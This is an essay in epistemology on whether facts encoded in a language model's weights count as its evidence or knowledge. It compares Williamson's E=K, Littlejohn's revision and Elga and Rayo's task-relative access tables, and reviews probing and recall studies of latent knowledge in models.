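Logins (2013), in *On Williamson's Account of Propositional Evidence*, criticises the first premise, in particular the idea that evidence is what a hypothesis explains. He first objects that people seldom choose between hypotheses in the way Williamson describes. When we learn something surprising, we usually just form a belief in response. Often we could not have thought of the hypothesis before we had the evidence.

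His second complaint uses a story adapted from Bas van Fraassen. A chevalier killed a maid he loved. In his grief, he built a tower just high enough for its shadow to cover, every afternoon, the spot where he had first declared his love. Years later he returns and sees where the shadow falls. The shadow's position is evidence that he declared his love there, but the declaration alone doesn't explain that position. One could reply that the declaration is part of the explanation, along with the tower's height and the sun's position. Logins answers that there is then no principled place to stop, and the full explanation would go back to the Big Bang.

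The story shows that evidence can support a claim that doesn't by itself explain it. But explanation is only one of the three functions of evidence that Williamson lists. The chevalier's observation also rules out the hypothesis that the shadow misses the spot, and it raises the probability that he has found the right place. Both of these functions seem to require a proposition. Logins doesn't claim that non-propositional evidence exists, only that this argument fails to rule it out.

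The argument from the jobs of evidence has a different problem. On the standard definition, one proposition is evidence for another if it raises the other's probability. A proposition that always had a probability of 1, such as a mathematical truth, can't do this, since taking it as given changes nothing. So E=K implies that the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 is part of your evidence, even though it isn't evidence for anything. A defender of E=K can accept this by distinguishing the evidence a person has from what counts as evidence for a particular hypothesis. But the three jobs all concern how evidence bears on hypotheses. The argument may therefore show that nothing unknown can support a hypothesis, but it doesn't show that everything a person knows is part of her evidence.

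Williamson can appeal to his general view that the way to defeat a theory of evidence is to produce a better one, and that we may accept a simple, powerful theory even if it sometimes conflicts with common sense. He already accepts another odd result of the standard definition, that anything which is evidence for some hypothesis is also evidence for itself, and he compares resistance to this with the old reluctance to count zero as a number. This defense is reasonable, but it makes the case for E=K depend more on the theory's simplicity and usefulness than on how we ordinarily use the word "evidence".

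### Can conclusions become evidence?

The third premise has a consequence that many people find suspicious. If all knowledge is evidence, then whatever a person comes to know by inference becomes evidence for her next inference. Zardini (2017), in *K ⊈ E* (the title means that not all knowledge is evidence), argues that this allows bootstrapping. Given a plausible principle about how we gain knowledge by inferences that are less than certain, a series of small steps that each look acceptable leads to unacceptable expansions of a person's evidence.

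To illustrate the worry, suppose you have seen so many red balls come out of the bag that you can know, without looking, that the next one was red. That proposition joins your evidence, which now includes one more red ball. You can then infer that the ball after that was red and add that too. After enough steps, your evidence includes the colours of a thousand balls you never saw.

Jeffrey Dunn raised a related objection, arguing that Williamson's account contradicts itself because it allows people to gain evidence by uncertain inferences, but its treatment of probability rules this out. Suppose you wake up, see light through the curtains, and conclude that the sun has risen, which the light makes 90% probable. If you update on the light, the probability should be 0.9. But if you come to know that the sun has risen by drawing this conclusion, it is part of your evidence, so its probability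 on your evidence must be 1. In *Knowledge-First Inferential Evidence*, Williamson replies that these are probabilities at different times. The probability is 0.9 once you have seen the light but haven't yet drawn the conclusion, and it becomes 1 when you draw the conclusion and thereby come to know it.

Dunn asked where the last increase comes from, since nothing new has reached you from outside. Williamson answers that you have accepted the conclusion outright in circumstances that make it knowledge. White smoke from the Sistine Chapel lets people know that there is a new pope, because the smoke is the official signal. Suppose instead that the cardinals had elected a pope, but the smoke came from a disaffected Swiss Guard who thought they were still voting. People would have believed the same truth without knowing it, and it would not have become part of their evidence.

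This shows that one such step is consistent, which is enough to answer Dunn's objection, but not that a thousand steps are harmless. Williamson can say that the series stops wherever an inference fails to produce knowledge, but if every ball in the bag is red and nobody is playing tricks, it is hard to say where that would be. He also accepts that enough draws can put someone in a position to know that all the balls are red. But then the next ball's being black is inconsistent with her evidence even before she sees it, yet his argument for the second premise relied on the intuition that it is consistent. Zardini similarly argues that Williamson's reason for not counting all justified true beliefs as evidence leads to an objection to counting all knowledge as evidence.

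### Littlejohn's revision

Clayton Littlejohn has proposed a more modest thesis that avoids this problem. On his revision, only true propositions are evidence, and whatever an agent knows without inference is part of its evidence. Inferred knowledge isn't guaranteed to be evidence too. You can still reason from the conclusion that the unseen ball was red, but that conclusion is a derived reason for further beliefs, not new evidence, so your evidence doesn't grow with each inference.

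Bird argues against restricting evidence to uninferred knowledge, because people forget where their conclusions came from. Suppose someone infers one fact from another, forgets the original fact, and later draws a further conclusion from the one she remembers. If only uninferred knowledge is evidence, she has no evidence for her latest conclusion, although she plainly has a good reason for it. This is common, because we tend to remember conclusions and forget the perceptions behind them. Scientists also count inferred claims as evidence. Advocates of evidence-based medicine, for example, want doctors to rely on clinical trials and on statistical analyses that combine many trials, all of which involve a great deal of inference. Littlejohn's derived reasons partly answer Bird, since the forgetful reasoner still has one. But the more such reasons can justify, the less it matters which propositions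 are strictly evidence.

Littlejohn and Williamson agree that evidence must be true. Littlejohn and Dutant (2021), in *Even if it might not be true, evidence cannot be false*, defend this requirement against philosophers who hold that internally identical people have the same evidence, and that this evidence includes propositions about their surroundings. On this view, a person who is deceived about their surroundings has the same evidence as someone who perceives them accurately, so some of the deceived person's evidence must be false.

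Under the revision, how the model came to encode the fact matters in the interaction case. If the training text stated that A and B are dangerous together, the model may be like someone who was told so, and many philosophers think that people can know what they are told without inferring it. If the text stated only that A blocks a certain enzyme and that the body needs this enzyme to break down B, the model would have to infer the interaction. On Littlejohn's view, the two facts about the enzyme could be evidence even if the conclusion was only a derived reason. On E=K, all three would be evidence if the model knew them.

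### How E=K differs from reliabilism

E=K differs from reliabilism, which is a theory of justification rather than evidence. The two are easy to confuse because whether someone knows something often depends on how reliably she came to believe it, but they can give different results for the same belief. Suppose a model is right about 99% of the pairs of medicines that users ask about, but wrongly believes that A and B are safe to take together. A reliabilist can say that this belief is justified, since a reliable process produced it. On E=K, the model's evidence can't include that A and B are safe together, because that is false and so the model doesn't know it.

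Williamson also separates how well a person's evidence supports a belief from how good the dispositions behind it are. A deceived person may be using good eyesight in bad circumstances, which makes her belief better than a guess even if she has no evidence for it. Someone can also have good evidence but bad dispositions. A prejudiced recruiter might closely read the applications of candidates of the race and gender he prefers and skim the others. Everything he comes to believe could be knowledge, and it could really favour one of the candidates he prefers. His fault is in how he gathers evidence, and it can't be seen in the evidence he ends up with.

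### What E=K implies for the interaction case

Under E=K, the fact that A and B interact is part of a language model's evidence if and only if the model knows it, whether or not the model can report it. Encoding the fact without knowing it is not enough. E=K doesn't settle whether encoding a fact can amount to knowing it.

The difference can be very large. Suppose two models both know that 98% of pairs of medicines like A and B are safe together, but only the second knows about the interaction. If they know nothing else relevant, the probability that the combination is safe is 0.98 on the first model's evidence and zero on the second's. Both might say that the combination is safe, but the first would have strong support for that answer, while the second would be contradicting its own evidence.

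Dropping the requirement that evidence be open to reflection doesn't make everything in the weights evidence, because knowledge has other requirements. Only truths can be known, and a model trained on a great deal of text encodes falsehoods and rumours as well as facts. Knowledge is also usually thought to require belief, and a network may carry information that it doesn't believe in any sense. Being stored inside the system is also not enough to make a fact evidence. Williamson points out that people are always in some precise internal physical state, which they normally know nothing about and could discover only through laborious scientific work. Facts about that state are not part of a person's evidence until she learns them. Similarly, when researchers use a probe to recover the interaction from a model's activations, the result is evidence for the researchers, but it doesn't follow that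 the model had that evidence.

It is therefore hard to see how the interaction could be evidence in the stored-only variant, where nothing the model says or does draws on the encoded fact. E=K doesn't require an agent to use what it knows, and people know many things that never affect what they do. But we say people believe those things partly because they would act on them if the occasion arose, and this model would never act on the interaction it encodes.

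E=K and access internalism differ most clearly on the used-but-not-reportable variant. The encoded interaction makes the model back down when a user objects, so there is more reason to think it believes the fact, and perhaps knows it. If it does know, its first answer went against its evidence, although it couldn't have discovered this by reflection. This result is a little awkward for Bird's definition, because if the model can't use the interaction as a premise when it considers whether A and B are safe, one may doubt that it "can gain knowledge by inference" from it. Bird would probably say that it can, because he sets aside the reasoner's failures and asks only whether the premise itself is good enough. But he also holds that we want evidence in order to draw conclusions from it, and a fact the model can't reason from doesn't serve that purpose.

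The case for knowledge is strongest in the variant where another question elicits the fact. A model that names B whenever a user asks for a list of A's interactions resembles a person who knows something but fails to think of it at the right moment. If the model does know about the interaction, that fact is part of its evidence whichever question it is answering, including the direct one it gets wrong, because E=K equates an agent's evidence with what it knows.

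## A third view: an agent can have information for one task and lack it for another

E=K fits awkwardly with the variant of the interaction case where another question elicits the fact, because the model seems to have the fact for one task and lack it for another. McCain's version of internalism already allows something like this, since it makes a person's available evidence depend on the question she is considering. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) develop the idea much further, though for information rather than evidence. They argue that to explain what people do, we have to say both what information they have and what each piece of it is available for.

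### The same information, differently available

Elga and Rayo call information "accessible" when it is immediately available. Two phone books can contain the same information but make it accessible for different purposes. Computer hackers in the early 1980s prized reverse phone books, which list entries by number, because they could look up the name behind a number and use it to win the confidence of the person they were trying to trick. An ordinary phone book for the same neighbourhood has the same listings, but finding the owner of 545-3899 in it means reading through hundreds of pages.

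Human memory often works the same way. Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, whom he rarely sees. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he says at once that she lives in flat 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he says he knows but can't come up with the name. He could redirect a letter addressed to her, but he couldn't greet her by name through her door.

Elga and Rayo also ask whether any English word ends in the letters "MT". One does, "dreamt", and people who struggle with the puzzle usually know how to spell it. If someone had told them beforehand that "dreamt" ends in "MT", they might have replied that they knew that already. Elga and Rayo think that solving the puzzle makes information solvers already had accessible for a new purpose, rather than giving them new information.

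Language models have Jack's trouble with many facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts. But when asked about them without the passage and in both directions (where did Oasis first play, and who first played at the Boardwalk?), they failed to recall 25–33% of the encoded facts without reasoning first. Models did worse on questions that reversed the order of the original text, but not when they could pick the answer from a list. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the models could not recall directly.

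### Access tables

Elga and Rayo define an elicitation condition as a choice situation, such as having to give someone's flat number when told her name. An access table has one row for each elicitation condition, listing the information an agent can use immediately in that condition. Jack's table has "Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H" in the row for finding a flat from a name, and nothing relevant in the row for finding a name from a flat. We can predict what an agent will do from its access table and what it wants, provided that it uses its information rationally.

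We can't explain why Jack answers one question but not the other just by saying whether he believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H. We would expect him to answer both if he believes it and neither if he doesn't. Saying that he has only a memory, which becomes a belief when he recalls it, still leaves his belief relative to the question, because we would have to say which questions lead him to recall it.

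The table below covers the variant of the interaction case in which another question elicits the fact. Suppose the model also rejects the answer "they are safe together" when a user proposes it and asks for a verdict. The model would then be like Lucille, an example in Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief*. Lucille can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but if someone asks whether the name was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course."

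| Elicitation condition | Information accessible in that condition |
|---|---|
| A user asks whether A and B are safe together | A and B are safe together |
| A user asks for a list of A's interactions | A interacts dangerously with B |
| A user proposes the answer "they are safe together" and asks whether it is right | A interacts dangerously with B |

In the stored-only variant, no row contains the interaction. In the used-but-not-reportable variant, only the row for judging a proposed answer contains anything relevant, because the encoded fact makes the model back down when a user objects. Even that row may contain less than the full fact, since the vaguer information that the combination is risky would explain just as well why the model backs down.

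An access table doesn't require the network to store a separate sentence for each entry. It records what a model can use at short notice, however the model's weights produce it. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison with people who order books and care only that they arrive quickly, not whether the seller had a copy in a warehouse or printed one on demand.

### Why a probe is not obviously a row

The researcher's probe also recovers the interaction, but it doesn't get a fourth row, because each row is an elicitation condition, a choice that the agent faces. A probe only reads the model's activations, and the model isn't choosing anything on the basis of the interaction. Similarly, a brain scan that revealed Beatrice's name in Jack's head wouldn't help him at her door. The encoding test that Calderon and colleagues used does correspond to a row, because continuing a passage is something the model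 itself does.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* discusses a machine, adapted from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, that receives two whole numbers. Component A registers whether the first is even, component B does the same for the second, and component C compares their results and reports whether the sum is even. The machine gives the same output for 2 and 4 as for 3 and 5. An engineer who opened it could learn from component A whether the first number was even, but nothing the whole machine does depends on that alone. The information is accessible to a part of the machine but not to the machine as a whole. Rewiring it so that component A controlled the output would make the information accessible to the whole, but the result would be a different machine.

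If researchers typed the probe's verdict into the model's context window, the model could use the fact, but only because they had supplied it. A successful probe can still be a sign that some row of the model's access table contains the fact. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt might bring out encoded facts that seem accessible only through a model's internals. But showing that a fact is in the table requires finding such a prompt, or some other task in which the model uses the fact.

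### From information to evidence

This account is not yet a theory of evidence, because Elga and Rayo explicitly allow what they call information to be false. To turn right on a bicycle, for example, a rider usually starts by steering left. Competent cyclists use this information whenever they turn, but most say the opposite when they explain how to ride. The row for explaining therefore contains a falsehood, as does the first row of the model's table. Few philosophers, and certainly not Williamson, would count either falsehood as evidence.

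To get a view of evidence, we have to add a standard that information must meet, and claim that evidence varies with the task as access does. If the standard is knowledge, the result is:

A proposition is part of an agent's evidence for a task if and only if the agent knows it and can access it when facing that task.

Whether the agent knows the proposition depends on its whole table. Elga and Rayo (2021) treat belief and knowledge this way in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, and deny that a single row determines either. Jack plausibly knows where Beatrice lives, because enough of his dispositions fit that knowledge. On the task-relative view, what he knows is part of his evidence when he redirects her letter, but not when he stands at her door wondering what to call her.

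The claim that evidence varies with the task needs its own argument, because Elga and Rayo show only that we need tables to explain behaviour. A defender of E=K can accept every row and say that the table lists which parts of an agent's evidence the agent can use, and when. The best reason to think that the evidence itself varies is that it seems reasonable for Jack to suspend judgment about the name of the person in 23-H until it comes to him. If his evidence at the door included her name, suspending judgment would go against that evidence.

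However, a difference in competence could explain this instead. Kearl (2023), in *Evidentialism and the Problem of Basic Competence*, describes apparent cases where two agents share the same evidence but are justified in drawing different inferences from it, merely because their competences differ. On this approach, someone who can't solve the "MT" puzzle has the same evidence as someone who can, but isn't in a position to infer the answer. This requires giving up evidentialism, so anyone who wants to keep it has a reason to make evidence itself relative to tasks.

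The task-relative view is externalist, because an agent can be able to use a fact without being able to find it by reflection. Elga and Rayo describe a patient whose brain damage leaves her unable to say how a slot is tilted, or to hold a card at the same angle. But when asked to put the card in the slot, she turns it correctly as she reaches out. If she knows the angle in some sense, then it is part of her evidence for that task, even though she couldn't discover it by reflection. Agents can also be wrong about their own tables, which Elga and Rayo think of as something a theorist works out from outside. The view would become internalist if it also required that the agent be able to reach the fact by reflection while doing the task, but it would then just be access internalism restricted to tasks.

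Like internalism, this view holds that storing a fact isn't enough to have it as evidence. It is less strict than Feldman's view, which limits evidence to current thoughts, because a table describes what an agent could use if a situation arose. A sleeper therefore keeps her evidence about where she lives. In the stored-only variant, the interaction isn't part of the model's evidence for anything. In the used-but-not-reportable variant, it is at most part of the model's evidence for deciding whether to stand by its answer. If another question elicits the fact and the model knows it, the fact can be part of the model's evidence for listing A's interactions but not for answering the direct question.

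### How finely to divide the conditions

These verdicts depend on how finely we divide the rows. If "answering questions about A" were a single condition, the table couldn't show that the model succeeds at one such question and fails at another. If every possible wording had its own row, the table would just list what the model does. Elga and Rayo want conditions fine enough to capture as many of an agent's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough to describe them systematically.

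Jang and colleagues' model, for example, failed on list entries for many capitals, so separate rows for sentences and list entries capture a real pattern. A row for one odd wording that happened to make the model err about A and B would not capture one. We also can't divide the conditions by time and place alone. Egan adapts an example of Stalnaker's in which Ron plays expert chess while sincerely giving his classmates terrible advice about their games. His moves and his advice need different rows, even though he is doing both at once.

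Elga and Rayo leave open whether each agent has a single correct table or whether different tables suit different theoretical purposes. This may not matter for predicting behaviour, but it does matter for evidence, because what a model is justified in believing shouldn't depend on the interests of whoever is describing it. Anyone who adopts the task-relative view of evidence therefore has good reason to hold either that some tables are objectively better than others or that it is sometimes indeterminate what evidence an agent has.

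### Does fragmentation explain anything?

Philosophers call an agent's mind fragmented when different parts of what it believes guide it in different situations. Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that these fragments aren't psychologically real. Psychologists divide memory into systems, but a cue can bring up one memory and not another within the same system. A picture of an octopus may remind someone of what she knows about octopuses but not of her beliefs about spiders, even if she stores both in the same place. Elga and Rayo can grant this, because they don't claim that the rows of their access tables correspond to parts of the mind. They compare the tables to ordinary decision theory, which assigns people degrees of belief without saying how the brain realises them.

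Norby's more serious charge is that fragmentation is trivial. A fragmentationist might propose that someone who believes something will act as if it were true whenever the fragment containing that belief is active. But to call a fragment active is just to say that it guides what she does, so the proposal amounts to saying that she will act as if the belief were true whenever she is disposed to do so. Norby thinks that if we instead spell out the conditions in which people use particular beliefs, those conditions fully explain what people do and the fragments add nothing.

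A weaker claim, that people act on their beliefs in some circumstances, doesn't distinguish belief from going along with something. Suppose someone says that the man with the gold tooth stole her hat. You know the tooth isn't gold, but you let it pass and, for the rest of the conversation, talk like someone who believes it is. Language models do something similar whenever they write fiction on request.

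Elga and Rayo can answer this objection only because they deny that having information in one row is enough for belief. They say we should ascribe a belief only when the whole table predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily associate with it. Someone who plays along about the gold tooth shows very little of that behaviour. The reply is vague about how much is enough, but so are our ordinary judgments about belief.

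Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, "Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience"*, raises the related worry that whatever an agent does, some table will fit it, so a table may only redescribe the agent's behaviour in a complicated way. Egan sympathises with fragmentation but thinks it needs further constraints. Theorists could require rows to match how the agent actually represents things or, as Elga and Rayo do, rely on general standards for interpreting behaviour.

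With such constraints, a table can give us more information than simpler descriptions can. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups but helps an artist draw a fat man with no beard. A second witness does the reverse. Both are confused, but that description leaves out the difference between them, which we can see in their tables. A row also commits us to predictions about new cases. If the model can access the interaction when it lists A's interactions, it should also include it when the request for the list is worded differently. If it doesn't, we have drawn the table wrongly. Norby is right that a table doesn't explain why the model fails at the direct question, and for that we need experiments on its internal workings.

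### Rows that contain too much

Another objection is that the theory attributes too much information to agents. In Elga and Rayo's formal version, each row holds a coherent set of probabilities over possible worlds (complete ways things could be). Suppose one row contains the facts that A blocks an enzyme, that the body needs this enzyme to break down B, and that a build-up of B is dangerous. Combining A and B is dangerous in every possible world where these facts hold, so the row also contains the interaction, even if the model never puts the three facts together.

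Elga and Rayo try to avoid the corresponding result for logic by limiting the logical information in a row to sentences that the agent has in mind. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that this doesn't work, because an agent that knows some premises and the relevant general rules of inference in one fragment also knows, in that fragment, everything that follows from them by those rules, however long the proof. First-year logic students seem to have the premises and the rules available together, which counts against replying that nobody ever does. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, calls fragmentation a "crude simplification" for a similar reason. People can often combine two or three facts and act on the result but fail with seven or eight, and dividing facts between fragments doesn't explain this.

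This objection damages the formal model more than the task-relative view of evidence, which needs only the idea that access varies with the task. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* keeps that idea while rejecting fragments. It defines access relative to a condition and a behaviour: a system has access to information for a given behaviour, in a given condition, if it is disposed to make that behaviour depend on the information. A model that can't combine the three facts in the time available won't make its answer depend on the interaction, so it lacks access to the interaction for that answer.

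### Failing to connect what one has

The task-relative view also seems to excuse agents too easily. Egan describes someone who promised to collect the children from school but keeps working because the promise has slipped his mind. Working is sensible given the information he is using, and it counts as rational under a rule for rational choice based only on the active row. But he should have been using the information about his promise. Likewise, if the interaction isn't part of the model's evidence for the direct question, the model's answer that A and B are safe together may be reasonable given that evidence.

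A defender can reply that we may criticise both an agent's whole table and what it does on the basis of one row. Egan describes a friend whose television went dark in a power cut, and who then went upstairs to check his email on his computer. The friend wasn't ignorant of the fact that computers need electricity, but he failed to use it, which is why people slap their foreheads after such mistakes. In the same way, a model that lists B among A's interactions but calls the combination safe has a fault that a model without that fact doesn't have.

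It is harder to say what a good table looks like. Egan suggests that if an agent's evidence supports something, it is generally better for the agent to have it available for more purposes. But nobody needs to think about the streets of New Brunswick while driving around Baltimore, and keeping beliefs apart can stop unreliable ones from spreading. A good table makes information available where it is likely to help, and information about the interaction would help answer a question about the safety of A and B. Egan leaves open whether failing to use it for that question is irrational and, if so, whether the fault is epistemic or practical.

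If the model knows about the interaction, E=K gives a simpler criticism, which is that the model's answer contradicts its evidence. On the task-relative view, the answer may fit the evidence the model has for the direct question, while the model is at fault for not having more of what it knows available for that question. This describes the failure more precisely but gives no single answer to how probable harm is on the model's evidence as a whole. Egan notes that philosophers have barely explored how evidence supports fragmented states of mind.

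## Do facts encoded in the weights amount to knowledge?

On both E=K and the task-relative view, a fact that a model encodes can be part of its evidence only if the model knows it. Machine-learning researchers often write that language models "know" things, but Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) note in *Inside-Out* that the field has not clearly defined what this means. They propose a definition and use it to test whether models know more than they express. Their results suggest that latent facts are common. It is less clear that the models know these facts in the sense that E=K requires, since philosophers usually take knowledge to involve a belief that is true, reliably formed and not true by luck.

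### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman and colleagues consider all the plausible answers to a question, and not just the one a model happens to give. They pair each correct answer with each incorrect one and use information from the model to score every answer. The model's degree of knowledge is the share of pairs that the scores put in the right order:

degree of knowledge = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

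If the degree is 1, they say that the model knows the fact perfectly.

The result depends on where the scores come from. An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. It might be the probability that the model produces the answer, or that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score can also use the model's activations. Gekhman and colleagues' internal score is the output of a probe they trained to predict from the activations whether an answer was correct. In their terms, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score orders the answers better than every external one.

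One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. The answer is Volvo Buses, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo Buses" and "Volvo") and four incorrect ones, making eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Gemma 2, a small model from Google, gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. In 1,000 attempts it never produced "Volvo Buses". These probabilities put three of the eight pairs in the right order, so the degree of knowledge was 0.375. When the model was prompted to judge each answer, the degree rose to 0.625. The probe ranked both correct answers above all the incorrect ones, so its degree was 1.

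The full study covered 1,700 questions about who married whom, who wrote a book, and which company made a product or released a musician's records. Gekhman and colleagues chose these topics because the answers are unambiguous and hard to guess. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, small open models from 2023 and 2024. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from each model, had another language model grade them, and added the right answer if it was missing.

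For every model and subject, the probe ordered the answers better than any external score. On average, the degree of knowledge was 40% higher in relative terms with the probe than with the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama, which did comparatively well when a prompt asked it to judge answers. In a smaller test of Qwen3-32B, a larger model from 2025, the gap was 12.5%.

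For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the probe still ranked it above every wrong one. Bad luck in sampling doesn't explain most of these cases, because the figure was still 7.2% when Gekhman and colleagues counted only questions for which the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

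A model can rank an answer first without accepting it, though. In the Volvo example, the probe estimated a probability of about 47% that "Volvo Buses" was correct, and 8% for "Volvo". Those were the two highest scores, so the model counts as knowing the fact perfectly, even though every answer was more likely to be wrong than right on these estimates. Similarly, someone who has no idea when two countries signed a treaty may still find the true year slightly more plausible than any other, but few people would say that she knows it.

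The definition also requires the model to rank correct answers above incorrect ones however the question is worded, but the study used only one wording per question because more would have taken too much computation. The study also did not check whether the model knew related facts, though Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that a model may need to know that Paris is in France to know that Paris is its capital.

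### What a probe's success shows

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had already trained probes to detect errors made by versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using ten datasets that ranged from trivia to mathematics and film reviews. The probes worked best on the activations at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Given a random pair of Mistral's trivia answers, one correct and one incorrect, a probe scored the correct one higher 85% of the time, compared with at most 75% for methods that used only the model's outputs. Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose one. For some kinds of question, including ones that Mistral usually got wrong, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points.

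The probes transferred poorly between datasets. A probe trained on one dataset and tested on another usually beat chance, but it rarely did better than the model's output probabilities alone. Transfer worked mainly between datasets that call on similar skills, such as two collections of factual questions. A probe's failure on a new subject is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals of truth, each tied to particular skills. The results thus also count against the theory that a model has a single internal mark for truth and believes whatever bears it.

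Even when a probe succeeds, the information may have come from the probe's own training, or the model may have it but not use it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate both possibilities with Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes used its activations to classify each square as black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. The activations might have recorded only the moves, and the probes might have learned the rules of the game and used them to compute the board. Or the activations might have contained information about the board that did not affect the network's output. To find out, the researchers edited the activations to change the encoded colour of a square. The network's predicted moves changed accordingly, which is strong evidence that it was using the information.

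The same doubts apply to drug interactions. Suppose researchers train a probe on thousands of pairs of drugs, each labelled safe or dangerous. The probe might learn that a drug that blocks an enzyme is dangerous with any drug the enzyme breaks down. If the model's activations contain only the separate facts that drug A blocks an enzyme and that the enzyme breaks down drug B, the conclusion that A and B interact comes from the probe. It would then be wrong to say that the model encodes the interaction, let alone knows about it.

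Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this. None of the people, companies or works in the questions they used to train the probe appeared in the questions they used to test it, and they checked that facts from the first set did not help with the second. Their probe was also linear, meaning it only multiplied activations by fixed numbers and added up the results, so it could do little reasoning of its own. It probably did find information that was in the models. But they did not edit the activations to see whether the models' answers would change, so their study leaves open how much of that information the models use.

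It is also unclear what information a probe detects. Gekhman and colleagues note that a probe can spot a wrong answer by detecting the model's uncertainty, even if the model encodes nothing about the right answer. Some of Orgad and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their probes scored 0.84 to 0.90 at predicting that a model would give more than ten different answers to the same question. They scored only 0.59 to 0.67 at predicting that it would keep giving the same wrong answer, which is what the model in the interaction case does.

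Comparing answers to the same question largely avoids this problem, since general uncertainty about a question affects all its answers. The probe in *Inside-Out* also did more than favour answers the model was likely to give. The correct answers in its training set were those the models gave by default, so it could have learned merely to prefer likely answers, but then it would have ranked correct answers the models never stated near the bottom. The most natural explanation is that the models encode some association, possibly weak, between the question and the right answer.

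### Newer models and reasoning before answering

Calderon and colleagues found that even the strongest models of 2025, which encode nearly all the facts tested, fail to recall many of them directly. The problem was worst for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones. But without reasoning it could recall only 63.3% of the obscure facts it encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. A little-known drug interaction is therefore the sort of fact that a strong model might encode but fail to state.

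Calderon and colleagues use "know" very differently from *Inside-Out*, though the two papers share three authors. They say a model knows a fact only if it usually answers all four of their questions about it correctly, with two wordings in each direction. On this definition, a model doesn't know a fact it can't state when asked, however well a probe ranks the answers. The papers differ over the meaning of "know", not over how models behave, so neither definition can settle whether E=K counts a latent fact as evidence.

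When models reasoned before answering, they recovered only 5–20% of the facts they didn't encode, but a far larger share of the facts they encoded and couldn't recall directly. This suggests they were mostly retrieving the answers rather than working them out from other facts. Even with reasoning, the strongest models failed on 11–12% of the facts.

Reasoning helps language models answer questions such as where a band played its first gig, which is surprising because there is nothing to work out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning a user can switch on and off. They asked each question up to 100 times and counted how often at least one answer was right. Reasoning raised this figure for every model, in some cases nearly doubling it. Questions that required several steps didn't benefit more than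 simple ones.

Part of the benefit came from extra computation. When the researchers replaced Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length, its accuracy on single attempts rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The rest came largely from recalling related facts. Flash gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. It answered correctly when the prompt included facts about the other kings from its own earlier reasoning, but not when it included meaningless text of similar length.

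Models don't seem to use reasoning to recall facts as well as they could. According to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), telling models that already reason to "think step-by-step" made them slightly better at recalling facts but no better at mathematics. For one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, the gains were just over one percentage point.

These experiments weaken the case for saying that a model doesn't know a fact merely because its first answer is wrong. When people remember a fact after a moment's thought, we often take that as a sign that they knew it all along. But one right answer in 100 attempts is much weaker evidence of knowledge, because a model that guessed a different year each time would sometimes be right too. The rise in Flash's accuracy on single attempts is better evidence, since guessing more widely would not produce it.

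### Tacit knowledge

Philosophers discussed whether networks can know things long before chatbots existed. In 1990, Martin Davies described tacit knowledge, which lies between having an explicit statement of a rule or fact and merely behaving as if one had it. Budding explains this with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions. A program with explicit knowledge would look up "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" in a database. At the other extreme, a network might have memorised the right completion for each sentence separately. A network with tacit knowledge has no database, but one internal mechanism accounts for all its answers that depend on where the Eiffel Tower is.

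Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge. The network's inputs and outputs must mean something, a common mechanism must produce the responses that depend on the same fact, and the inputs about that fact must share a feature that activates the mechanism. Researchers can test for a common mechanism by interfering with the network. If one mechanism produces the answers to every question about the Eiffel Tower, altering it should change them all, whereas altering one memorised completion should change only that completion.

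Davies doubted that networks could meet the third condition. A network's activations for "coffee" differ slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so all the inputs about coffee may have nothing in common. Budding replies that similarity is enough. Language models convert words with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, which can lead them to process those words in similar ways. The edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to another city supports this reply, because it also affected answers to questions worded differently. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Other experiments suggest that such mechanisms can be quite narrow. The model that Jang and colleagues taught about invented countries could complete a sentence about a capital but not a list entry, so the mechanism that completed the sentence did not work for the list.

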